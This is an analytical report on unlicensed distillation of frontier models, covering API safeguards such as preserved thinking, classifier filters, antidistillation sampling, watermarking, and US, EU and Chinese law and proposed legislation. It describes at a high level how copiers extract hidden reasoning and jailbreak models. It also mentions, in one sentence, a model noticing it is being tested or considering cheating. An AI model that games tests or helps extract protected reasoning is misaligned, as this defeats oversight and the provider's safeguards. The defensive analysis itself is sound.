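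Anthropic's API now runs a check, called "preserved thinking", that everything the model saw before a thinking block is unchanged, including the developer's instructions, the list of tools and the earlier messages. If something has changed, the API returns an error. The developer can choose to have the block removed instead, and Claude then answers without seeing its earlier reasoning. For Claude Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the check applies to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone.

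On several of these models, a thinking block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. This makes it harder for a copier to continue saved conversations after a ban. It also protects ordinary customers, because a leaked conversation no longer exposes the private information in its hidden reasoning.

Anthropic also uses a two-stage system of classifiers, which are models that sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, to block attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the advantage of this design for its filters against other kinds of misuse. A first classifier that takes little compute checks everything and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. If the first flags 5% of legitimate requests and the second wrongly blocks one in 50 of those, only 0.1% of legitimate requests fail, and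 the second classifier, which takes more compute, has to check only a small part of the traffic.

Filters built for another purpose can also stop copying. Fable's filters against cyberattacks, for example, led Zhipu to give up trying to distil the model. Javaheri and colleagues consider this kind of filter sensible because it covers a narrow subject. They see no equivalent for mathematics, where a researcher and a copier may both ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps would harm both.

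### Altering the responses

A provider could keep answering a suspected copier's questions but make the answers less useful for training. The American agencies' September advisory recommends altering responses to suspected copiers.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to do this through the teacher's choice of tokens. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. It then makes a second copy of the stand-in and shifts its weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the original does, training on that token would tend to make a student worse too. The teacher therefore favours such tokens when it writes:

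score = ln(teacher's probability) / *τ* + *λ* × Δ

Δ = (ln(worse copy's probability) − ln(stand-in's probability)) / *ε*

Here *ε* is the size of the shift in the weights, *λ* sets the strength of the alteration, and *τ* is the temperature. A softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. Suppose *τ* is 1, *λ* is 0.5, and the teacher is choosing the next word in a proof:

| Token | Teacher's probability | Δ | Probability after the alteration |
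| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "so" | 0.600 | −1 | 0.356 |
| "then" | 0.399 | +1 | 0.643 |
| "carrot" | 0.001 | +1 | 0.002 |

The teacher is now more likely to write "then" than "so", which makes little difference to a reader. It still almost never writes "carrot", because its own probabilities also affect the choice. Each token requires two extra runs of the small stand-in.

Savani and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the stand-in was a Qwen model, and the student was a Llama model. The teacher could still get 70% of the answers right while training on its traces made the student worse than before. Raising the teacher's temperature, a cruder way to spoil the traces, did as much damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

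Later tests were less encouraging. Libon and colleagues used the same models and found that the result depended on what they assumed the copier could do. Even with the weakest copier they considered, the student was significantly more accurate than in the original test. Javaheri and colleagues found that defences, including altered responses and reasoning summaries, could look effective straight after distillation but lose most of their effect once the student was trained with reinforcement learning. They tested only small student models on mathematics, but reinforcement learning is a normal part of training, and they knew of no earlier test of a distillation defence that had included it.

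The method also makes the teacher worse for everyone who receives the altered responses. Libon and colleagues report that lowering the teacher's accuracy by 20% lowers the student's by about 40%. The lightest alteration that Javaheri and colleagues tried reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, which they thought would already be too much for a commercial service. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests should measure whether the altered reasoning is fluent and useful to readers, as well as whether it is accurate.

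Developers can also rewrite the trace after the teacher has finished it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting reduced students' accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, to about 10%, close to random guessing. Changing only 30 tokens in each trace had limited effect.

Altering responses only for suspected copiers would spare most customers, but I expect that altering a legitimate customer's responses by mistake would do more harm than blocking that customer. A blocked customer gets an error message and can complain, while one who gets a subtly worse answer may rely on it without realizing it is worse.

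### Finding the teacher's text in the student

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in a model's text. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each token, and the model slightly favours one half, called the green half. Ordinary text contains about 50% green tokens and watermarked text contains more. Readers can't see the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

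A student trained on watermarked text may also learn to favour green tokens slightly. Suppose 52% of its tokens are green, instead of the expected 50%. A sample of 1,000 tokens would have 520 green tokens instead of 500, which could easily be chance because the standard deviation is about 16. A sample of 100,000 would have 52,000 instead of 50,000. The standard deviation is then 158, so the excess is more than 12 standard deviations and chance is not a plausible explanation. The provider can collect a sample this large if the student is sold to the public or its weights are available.

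Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that this can work. They detected watermarked training data in a student model with high confidence even when it made up only 5% of the fine-tuning text. However, they did not test a copier determined to avoid detection, which Libon and colleagues say watermark tests should include. Javaheri and colleagues also warn that methods relying on subtle patterns in text are often brittle.

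A fingerprint can be more conspicuous than a watermark. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, showed that the company could add definitions of made-up tools to the model's instructions. They class this as a defence against distillation. If a rival's model later tried to use one of those tools, it would be hard to explain as a coincidence.

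Even a clear match would not show how the teacher's text reached the student's training data. A provider would need account records or other evidence to establish that. It would also find the match only after the student had been trained.

### What Anthropic reported in October

Anthropic announced on 12 October 2026 that the number of reasoning tokens copiers extracted had fallen by 90% to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic said its system for preventing distillation wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It called the system "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons" and said it had banned tens of thousands of accounts.

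Anthropic made these measurements itself, and nobody has independently audited them. KultureGeek reports that the company had internal and external teams try to defeat the classifiers, and fixed the weaknesses those teams found. According to Clubic, Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the safeguards will remain effective. The company also can't count reasoning that copiers extracted undetected, so the true fall could be smaller.

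How much a cut in extraction matters depends on how much copiers were taking before. If a laboratory had been extracting 43 billion reasoning tokens, a 90% cut would leave it 4.3 billion, as many as in DeepSeek's whole distillation set for R1, and it could still train a student model much as DeepSeek did. A 99% cut would leave 430 million, and the laboratory would have to be far more selective.

The figure also covers only reasoning, and Claude's final answers are still useful for training. A copier may turn to another provider or buy conversations from a reseller. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but calls purchased conversations "an elusive vector". Tying thinking blocks to accounts makes these conversations less valuable, but they still contain the answers.

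It is plausible that Anthropic has made Claude's hidden reasoning much harder to collect, especially since it fixed a specific weakness that outside researchers had confirmed. But this doesn't mean that distillation of Claude has fallen by 90%.

### What a 0.1% error rate means

If a provider receives ten million requests a day, nearly all of them legitimate, a filter that wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones will reject about 10,000 of them every day. Anthropic says its rate is below 0.1%, so 10,000 is an upper limit for a service of that size.

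The share of blocked requests that are legitimate depends on how common copying is. The table is for a filter that catches 95% of copiers' requests.

| Copiers' requests a day | Copiers' requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of all blocked requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,999 | 91% |

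If the safeguards drive copiers away, most of the requests the safeguards block will come from innocent customers. A provider that automatically bans accounts after a block would have to be increasingly careful not to ban these customers.

Errors also add up over long tasks. If errors are independent, a coding agent that sends 50 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful block. They probably aren't independent, because customers whose work resembles extraction, such as researchers who study how models reason, would be blocked much more often than average, and most others almost never.

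Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when Claude produces no answer. The charge is meant to make repeated attempts expensive. Charges for wrongly blocked requests are small in total. If each request contained 10,000 tokens, at $5 per million, 10,000 such requests a day would cost customers $500. But customers may reasonably object to paying anything for the provider's mistake, and the interruption to their work may cost them far more than the charge.

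### Broken software and lost revenue

Preserved thinking can break software that has nothing to do with copying. For example, if a coding assistant puts the current time in its instructions to Claude, the instructions change with every request, so every earlier thinking block fails the check and the API returns an error. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide for developers lists other common practices that now fail, such as changing the list of tools during a session, deleting temporary reminders, or shortening the start of a long conversation while keeping the recent reasoning.

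Anthropic offers replacements for most of these. The assistant could keep its original instructions unchanged and add the time in a new message. Developers who don't want to rewrite their software can let the API drop the affected blocks, but Claude may then have to redo some of its thinking, which can significantly increase the number of tokens they pay for. Leaving the start of a conversation unchanged does make requests cheaper and faster, because the API can reuse earlier computation. Users of Claude's own apps don't have to do anything.

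Anthropic also loses revenue. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. At Claude Opus list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $5 million if they were all input and $25 million if they were all output. The company may gain more than it loses in revenue if its rivals fall behind.

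### Less for outsiders to see

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to check. A customer who gets a strange answer has only a summary of the reasoning to help work out what went wrong. Customers also pay for the hidden reasoning at the same rate as the answer, according to Anthropic's documentation.

Researchers lose more, because a summary might leave out a sentence showing that the model noticed it was being tested, or considered cheating before it gave a correct answer. Hiding token probabilities also removes a way to measure how close a model came to giving a different answer. Summaries do reduce the risk of exposing passwords and other secrets in the reasoning, but a provider could keep that protection for the public and still show full traces to approved researchers. Anthropic set a precedent for treating researchers differently when it cut off OpenAI but made an exception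 for safety evaluations, though the provider would still decide who qualifies.

Savani and colleagues hoped that altering reasoning traces would reduce the pressure to hide them. This would only partly help researchers, who could read the whole trace but would have a less reliable record of how the model normally reasons, because some of the words would have been chosen to hinder the training of a student model.

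## Which existing laws unlicensed copying may break

When technical defences fail, a developer can sue the copier, and prosecutors can act if the copying was a crime. American courts have said very little about distillation so far. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, wrote that developers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms but that none had sued. A 2026 analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, reports no published decision directly on the subject. Lawyers therefore have to argue from cases about song lyrics, insurance quotes and social-media posts.

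### Breach of contract

A developer that sues for breach of contract has to show that the copier agreed to its terms and broke an enforceable one, and that the breach caused a loss. Agreement is the easiest of these to show, because American courts generally bind users to terms that a website displays conspicuously, and Anthropic makes customers accept its terms before they can open an account. But a copier who needs no account may avoid liability. In 2024, a court held that Facebook's terms did not prohibit the company Bright Data from collecting public pages without logging in.

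It is harder to show that a contractual ban on training competing models is enforceable. Contracts fall under state law, and the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because Congress deliberately left that material free to copy. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer that doesn't own its model's answers can't use a contract to control copying of them as an owner could.

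Henderson and Lemley rely heavily on a case they consider almost exactly the same situation as distillation. Genius, a website whose users transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying the transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued Google for breaking the website's terms. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because it amounted to an attempt to control reproduction. In 2024 the California judge William Alsup rejected a similar claim by the social network X. He thought X was trying to set up a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted.

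Other courts disagree. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Many courts still follow that decision, so a developer's chances of winning depend partly on where it sues.

Terms against false names, resale and use from China should be easier to enforce than the ban on training. They have little to do with copying, so a court could uphold them even if it struck down the ban. But a company may find it hard to prove that a false name caused it a loss if the customer paid the full price. The ban on competing may also face an antitrust challenge. Companies can usually choose their customers, but courts are more suspicious when a company makes customers promise not to compete with it.

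Even a valid contract binds only the parties to it. If a customer posts Claude's answers online and a stranger trains a model on them, the stranger hasn't broken any promise to Anthropic.

A negotiated licence is a firmer basis for a lawsuit because both sides know who agreed to what, which is much harder to establish with thousands of false accounts. According to the law firm Proskauer, Fastcase licensed legal data to the AI company Alexi, then ended the licence and sued for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets, among other claims. Alexi says it stayed within the agreement.

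### Copyright in answers and weights

Copyright law applies even to people who are not a developer's customers, but the developer can sue only over material whose copyright it owns. Henderson and Lemley think a developer probably owns no copyright in its model's answers or weights.

In the United States, only a human can be an author. The Copyright Office compares prompting a model to giving instructions to a commissioned artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model determines the rhymes and the words, so the poem has no human author and nobody owns it. A user who rewrites the poem may own the changes. The developer has even less claim to authorship than the user, since it didn't ask for the poem. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they have in the answers to their customers. Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its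 terms, but it has no copyright in the answers to withhold, so it can't sue over them for copyright infringement.

Whether copyright protects a model's weights is a closer question. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The weights also work as a procedure for computing answers, and American copyright doesn't cover procedures. The best counterargument is that copying a program's machine code infringes copyright even though people can't read the code. Henderson and Lemley reply that machine code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while the weights are not.

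A developer could claim copyright in its training data as a creative compilation, but it usually collects and filters most of the data automatically. It probably owns the code that runs the model, though a thief can often run the weights with other software. The lack of copyright also weakens the licences on open-weight models, because developers normally enforce them by withdrawing permission to copy a copyrighted work.

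### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

Trade-secret law suits model weights much better than copyright does, because a trade secret doesn't need a human author. The information must be valuable because others don't know it, the owner must take reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the defendant must have acquired, used or disclosed it improperly. Closed weights and private training methods easily meet the first two conditions, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Breaking into a server to copy them would meet the third.

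Distillation is a harder case because reverse engineering is normally a lawful way to learn a secret. Anyone can buy a rival's engine, take it apart and use what they learn. If the owner of a trade secret could forbid this, few inventors would bother with a patent. A patent expires after about 20 years and requires them to explain the invention, while a trade secret has no expiry date and never has to be published. A customer who pays for an API and studies its answers looks a lot like the engine's buyer. Henderson and Lemley suggest that recovering a model's last layer, as Carlini and colleagues did, is even closer to traditional reverse engineering.

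The developer's best precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public insurance website in four days. A federal appeals court held that taking so many by machine could be improper, even though each quote was public. The law firm Beck Reed Riden says a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. But the court reasoned that the website's owner had permitted only as many queries as a human could make. An API is meant for software, so large numbers of automated queries are much less suspicious.

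The developer has a better argument when the copier used a false identity. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lists misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. A laboratory that Anthropic would have turned away, and that opened its accounts under false names, is more like someone who lied to get into a factory than someone who took apart an engine they bought.

The newsletter legallayer argues in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* that a company loses the reverse-engineering defence if it knowingly breaks a term against distillation that it has accepted. It cites *Bowers v. Baystate*, in which a court enforced a contractual ban on reverse engineering. Henderson and Lemley note that courts are split on such bans.

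The developer would still have to identify the trade secret. It sells its model's answers to customers, so it would have to argue that the secret is the capability behind them. Hidden reasoning traces are a stronger candidate because providers work to keep them from customers.

The provider would also have to prove that its model's answers were used in training. Elon Musk testified that using other companies' models to "validate" one's own was standard practice. Validation involves large numbers of structured queries, as distillation does, so the provider may not be able to tell the two apart from its records.

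### Hacking and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Many courts once applied it to anyone who broke a website's terms of use. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access only if they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them. A customer with a valid account therefore doesn't break the Act by using a model's answers to train a rival model.

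A banned customer is in a worse position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. A laboratory that opens new accounts after a ban, or uses stolen API keys, could face the same claim. It is less clear whether someone who opens a first account under a false name lacks authorisation, since the provider gave them access.

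Tricking a model into revealing its hidden reasoning might count as entering an off-limits part of the system. Henderson and Lemley are sceptical of a similar argument about jailbreaks, because the user only asks questions and doesn't get past a password. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but it wouldn't help a developer if the reasoning isn't copyrighted.

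Federal wire fraud requires the use of electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through important lies. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors don't have to show that the defendant meant to cause the victim a financial loss. The ruling could matter in a case against a laboratory that lied about its identity but paid the list price, though prosecutors would still have to show that access to a model, or its answers, counts as property.

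### Patents

A patent owner can stop others from making, using or selling an invention, even if they worked it out independently. But the patent covers only the invention it describes. A developer could patent a new training method, but a rival that trains on the answers of the developer's model may never use that method. Someone who runs stolen weights would be more likely to infringe a patent, because the model itself might contain a patented design.

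In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) argues that lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from the learning that accumulates through training and feedback. AI companies use contracts to settle who benefits from that learning.

### The European Union and China

The EU's trade-secrets directive also lets people study and test a product to learn its secrets, but only if they have no valid legal duty not to. Contract terms that forbid distillation could therefore matter more there than in the United States. Unlike American law, EU law also has a special right protecting databases that took a substantial investment to compile. But the EU's top court has held that investment in creating the data doesn't count, which is a problem for a company whose model generates the data. The right is also limited to database makers based in Europe, so it would not help most American developers.

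European courts disagree about what weights contain. A Munich court ruled that song lyrics were embedded in GPT-4's weights, while Britain's High Court ruled that an image model's weights contained no copies of works, according to The Decoder's *Encyclopedia Britannica sues OpenAI for training on nearly 100,000 articles without permission*. If the Munich court is right, someone who copies stolen GPT-4 weights may also be copying the lyrics, but the claim would belong to the songwriters rather than OpenAI.

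A Chinese court ruling directly protects model weights. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, had trained a model on artists' drawings to turn users' photos and videos into cartoon characters. The camera app B612, run by the company Yiruike, later launched a similar effect. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that the architecture and some of the internal data of the two models were highly identical, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences.

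On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a judgment for Douyin under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law but not under copyright law, according to Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*. It reasoned that Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a competitive advantage from it, and that Yiruike had violated the industry's recognised business ethics by using the model directly. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes this as the first Chinese ruling to protect a model's structure and parameters in this way. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* reports that the Supreme People's Court later included the case in a list meant to help courts decide similar cases consistently.

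The court's reasoning would fit a company that used stolen weights. It fits distillation less well, because a student model has its own weights and a comparison like the court's might show little similarity to the original model. A laboratory could also defend its business ethics by citing the Chinese government's view that distillation is neutral and used everywhere.

A revision of the same law, in force since October 2025, may be more useful against false accounts. It forbids businesses from using fraud or bypassing technical controls to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. A developer would have to persuade a Chinese court that its model's answers count as data it lawfully holds.

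### Three cases under American law

| Claim | Someone steals the weight file | A rival uses false accounts | A company buys transcripts from a reseller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of contract | Only if the thief had a contract, as an employee or partner would | Clear breach, but the ban on training may be unenforceable | None against the buyer |
| Copyright | Doubtful | Very weak | Very weak for the developer |
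| Trade secrets | Strong | Arguable, especially for hidden reasoning | Depends on what the buyer knew |
| Hacking | Strong against an intruder | Arguable after a ban or with stolen keys | Unlikely |
| Wire fraud | Possible if the thief lied to get access | Arguable | Unlikely unless the buyer joined the scheme |
| Patents | Possible if the model contains a patented invention | Unlikely | Unlikely |

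Under *Van Buren*, an employee who was allowed to open the weight file may not have broken the hacking law by copying it. The copying may still be trade secret theft, which is also a federal crime, with heavier penalties if the thief intended to benefit a foreign government. The developer has to act fast, because a court can punish the thief but can hardly make the weights secret again once they have spread across the internet, as LLaMA's did.

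The developer has several plausible claims against a rival that used false accounts, but it may not be able to collect any money. A Chinese laboratory with no assets in the United States could ignore an American judgment. The developer would have more leverage over a company that does business in the United States.

The buyer of transcripts is liable for taking a trade secret only if the transcripts contain one and the buyer knew, or had reason to know, that someone had acquired it improperly. A very low price, or a seller that refuses to say where the transcripts came from, might give the buyer reason to know. Beck Reed Riden raises the same question about a start-up that unknowingly builds on an open-weight model distilled from a closed one. The best copyright claim over the transcripts may belong to the reseller's customers, who wrote the prompts and perhaps pasted in their own code.

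### The charge of inconsistency

Critics accuse developers of hypocrisy for training on other people's work and then objecting when others train on theirs. In *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, Jenkins (2026) compares Anthropic to a cat that stands on the same pier as another cat and reports it for fishing.

The charge of hypocrisy is strongest when comparing what each side took. Novelists own the copyright in their novels, but Anthropic probably owns none in Claude's answers. A laboratory with an API account may have paid for those answers, whereas authors accused Anthropic of downloading books in bulk from pirate libraries, as Fortune (2026) noted when Anthropic complained about distillation. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' lawsuit. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*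 reports that music publishers are also suing Anthropic for over $3 billion for its use of more than 20,000 songs.

Anthropic's defence in the music cases is fair use, the American rule that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Developers argue that training qualifies because it transforms the material into something new. Training a new model on Claude's answers seems just as transformative. If courts accepted the defence for developers' own training but rejected it for training on their models' answers, developers could train on everyone's work while forbidding competitors to train on theirs.

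The best reply is that how a company gets its material matters. In the authors' case, a judge ruled that training Claude on books was fair use but that other uses of pirated copies were not, according to AFP's *Publishers accuse Google of stealing copyrighted content in new lawsuit*. The judge, Alsup, had also ruled against X. Anthropic had spent tens of millions of dollars buying millions of books, cutting off their spines and scanning them, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Publishers sue Meta, claiming it violated copyrights in training AI*. On this view, the $1.5 billion is for taking pirated copies, not for learning from books. By the same rule, a laboratory may learn from Claude's answers but may not use false names or stolen payment cards to get them.

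Developers can also argue that a distilled model is meant to replace its teacher, whereas a model trained on a thriller doesn't usually replace the thriller. This difference matters because courts consider market harm in fair-use cases. According to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Five publishers sue Meta over Llama training data*, a judge ruled for Meta in June 2025 because the writers suing it had shown too little evidence of such harm, though he stressed the decision was narrow. This reply is weaker than the one about conduct, because publishers now allege that Google's Gemini writes books that compete directly with the originals.

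The reply about conduct works well against a rival with thousands of false accounts. The Ohio company used its own name and paid the list price, so the contract is the only basis for stopping it, and some developers may have broken other websites' terms to collect their own data. The reply fails against someone who trains on chatbot answers posted online. Willems (2025), in *The Fair Use Paradox*, asks why that should be forbidden if OpenAI can train on New York Times articles posted online.

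One consistent position is to allow both kinds of training. In *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Bryan Casey had already argued that machine-learning systems should generally be free to train on databases, whether or not the contents are copyrighted. Henderson and Lemley point out that a ruling that made anti-copying terms easier to enforce would also help websites sue developers for collecting their pages, which gives developers a reason to ban accounts instead of suing.

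## What governments have done and could do

A developer that wins a lawsuit against a Chinese laboratory may never collect any money. Governments can stop companies from supplying the laboratory, freeze its assets or refuse to buy its products. By December 2026 the US government had issued warnings about distillation and tightened its controls on chips, but most of its stronger measures against distillation itself were still proposals.

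| Measure | Whom or what it targets | Legal basis | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House memorandum | Federal agencies, which are to help AI companies | The White House's authority over agencies | Issued 23 April |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | American AI companies | None needed; it is advice | Published in September |
| H.R. 8283 | Foreign distillers and account resellers | A new statute, plus emergency powers from 1977 | Through committee, not yet law |
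| AI Cyber Defense Act | Standards for American developers | A new statute | Announced 22 October |
| Entity List | Named foreign companies | Existing export-control law | No listing over distillation by mid-October |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Access to two models | Existing export-control law | Lifted at the end of June |
| Chip rental rule | Data centres that serve Chinese companies | Existing export-control law, though lawyers question the fit | In force since 19 November |
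| Procurement bans | Chinese models in government systems | A Homeland Security order, for DeepSeek only | Two House committee chairmen want a wider ban |

### Warnings and shared information

The White House science office sent the April memorandum to the heads of federal departments. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the office promised to tell American companies who was trying to distil their models and how, help them coordinate their defences, and develop best practices with them. It also promised to "explore a range of measures" against the foreign actors. Uren mocked this last promise as a commitment to explore measures without taking any. The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

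In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI tell companies to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, and for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. Checking for these signs would catch a careless copier but would probably miss a campaign spread as thinly over its accounts as the one Anthropic described in June. The agencies also recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to many models, which is more likely to reveal such a campaign.

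AI companies hesitate to share information about distillation because exchanges between competitors can violate antitrust law. An article in Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that members of the Frontier Model Forum shared little about distillation for this reason. The article, written by someone who works at the Law Reform Institute, argues that narrow exchanges about fraudulent accounts would survive a legal challenge, but predicts that cautious company lawyers will slow them down anyway. The institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to state that such exchanges are acceptable. The two agencies issued a similar statement for cybersecurity in 2014, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law in 2015. A statement on distillation may be the easiest of the measures under discussion, and it would give Beijing nothing to retaliate against.

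### The bills in Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later, and the bill tracker The Lobby (2026) lists the vote on the amended bill as 43 to 0. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

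In the spring, Just Security said Congress might add H.R. 8283 to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four export bills whose provisions lawmakers were trying to add in November, and H.R. 8283 isn't one of them. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. The committee vote for the bill was unanimous, which suggests that Democratic control alone wouldn't stop it from passing.

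As introduced, the bill would give the State Department and other agencies 180 days to identify the foreign entities that had distilled American models without permission and those that had supplied the accounts. The State Department would publish the distillers' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". Just Security considers this fact-finding valuable in itself. Sanctions usually rest on evidence the government keeps secret, and the public record doesn't show how much any particular laboratory depends on distillation.

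Under the bill, a committee of agencies would have to vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their assets. FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the bill, emphasises both penalties. But the bill requires the vote only for attacks that take place after the first assessment is complete, so the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 would not trigger it. The president could still freeze assets over those campaigns, and the Commerce Department could use its existing powers to add the companies behind them to the Entity List.

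A second House bill, the bipartisan AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define a distillation attack and write voluntary standards for preventing one (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The Republican sponsor, Pat Harrigan, told Johnson that China can stay 6 to 12 months behind by distilling for 5% to 10% of what American companies spend. That implies a 10- to 20-fold saving, well above the several-fold saving in computing power that Epoch AI considers likely.

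### What the law would forbid

H.R. 8283 defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The copier's queries must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- they get round an access control, such as an identity check or a regional block
- they use false or unauthorised credentials
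- they break a term that specifically bans using the model's outputs to build or improve other models

Training that follows the owner's terms, or that the owner has authorised, doesn't count. The owner has to be American.

The third condition causes most of the difficulty, because it makes the law depend on each company's terms of service. Suppose a firm in Berlin uses Claude to write practice conversations for training its customer-service model. Anthropic's terms restrict the training of competing systems, so this is probably allowed. If Anthropic changed its terms to ban training any model at all, the same work would legally become a model extraction attack, even though Congress hadn't changed the law. The word "improve" also covers a developer that only uses Claude to grade the answers of the developer's own model.

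A narrower law could punish the deception instead. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the United States should be ready to sanction "industrial-scale fraud" but not distillation itself. Such a law might cover anyone who deceives a provider to get a closed model's answers, or knowingly buys answers obtained that way, and then trains a model on them. The table compares the two definitions.

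| Case | H.R. 8283 as introduced | A law that requires deception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google trains Gemini Flash on a larger Gemini model | Not covered | Not covered |
| A developer trains on answers from an open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered |
| A start-up trains on chatbot answers that strangers posted online | Probably not covered, as it sent no queries | Not covered |
| The Berlin firm generates practice conversations | Depends on the provider's terms | Not covered |
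| A student in London, using her own name, trains a small model in breach of the terms | Covered | Not covered |
| The Ohio company trains a rival chatbot in breach of the terms | An attack, but the penalties apply only to foreigners | Not covered |
| Researchers in Shanghai hide their location to run a small, published experiment | Covered | Covered, unless the law exempts research |
| A laboratory uses thousands of false accounts | Covered | Covered |
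| A laboratory buys saved conversations from a reseller | Probably not covered | Covered if it knew how the seller got them |

The bill counts any foreign person who carries out an attack as an "entity of concern", wherever that person lives. That would include a British student in London who carried out an attack, even though the bill's sponsors are concerned about China and Russia. The State Department presumably wouldn't put the student on a public list of attackers, but the bill would allow it to.

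A more serious gap is that the bill may not cover a laboratory that buys conversations from a reseller. It defines an attack in terms of querying, and the buyer may never have sent a query. The bill does cover the reseller, as a "fraudulent account network provider", and it sensibly exempts services that only disguise a user's location to protect free expression. Despite the bill's title, its definition of an attack also doesn't cover a thief who takes the file of weights, since that doesn't involve querying either, but other laws already deal with such theft.

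Investigators could also mistake testing for copying. The bill lets them infer the purpose of queries from their volume, structure and concentration on one capability, from the use of several coordinated accounts, and from timing that matches another model's development. A safety institute that tests a model for hacking skills shortly before a rival's release could show all of these signs.

An exemption for testing and for published, non-commercial research would protect both the institute and the Shanghai researchers. It would need to limit how much a laboratory can collect, or a laboratory could claim it by publishing a paper about each of its campaigns. The limit would have to apply to the laboratory's total across all its accounts, since a limit per account would only encourage it to open more.

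A law that covered distillation only when it involved deception would be almost as useful against the Chinese laboratories as a broader one. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies, so they have to lie to get an account or buy access from someone who has lied. The main drawback is that developers would have only contract law to use against rivals that are honest about who they are.

### The Entity List and asset freezes

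American companies need a licence to export to a company on the Entity List. In mid-June Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to it. The administration didn't go ahead, because it wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Uren.

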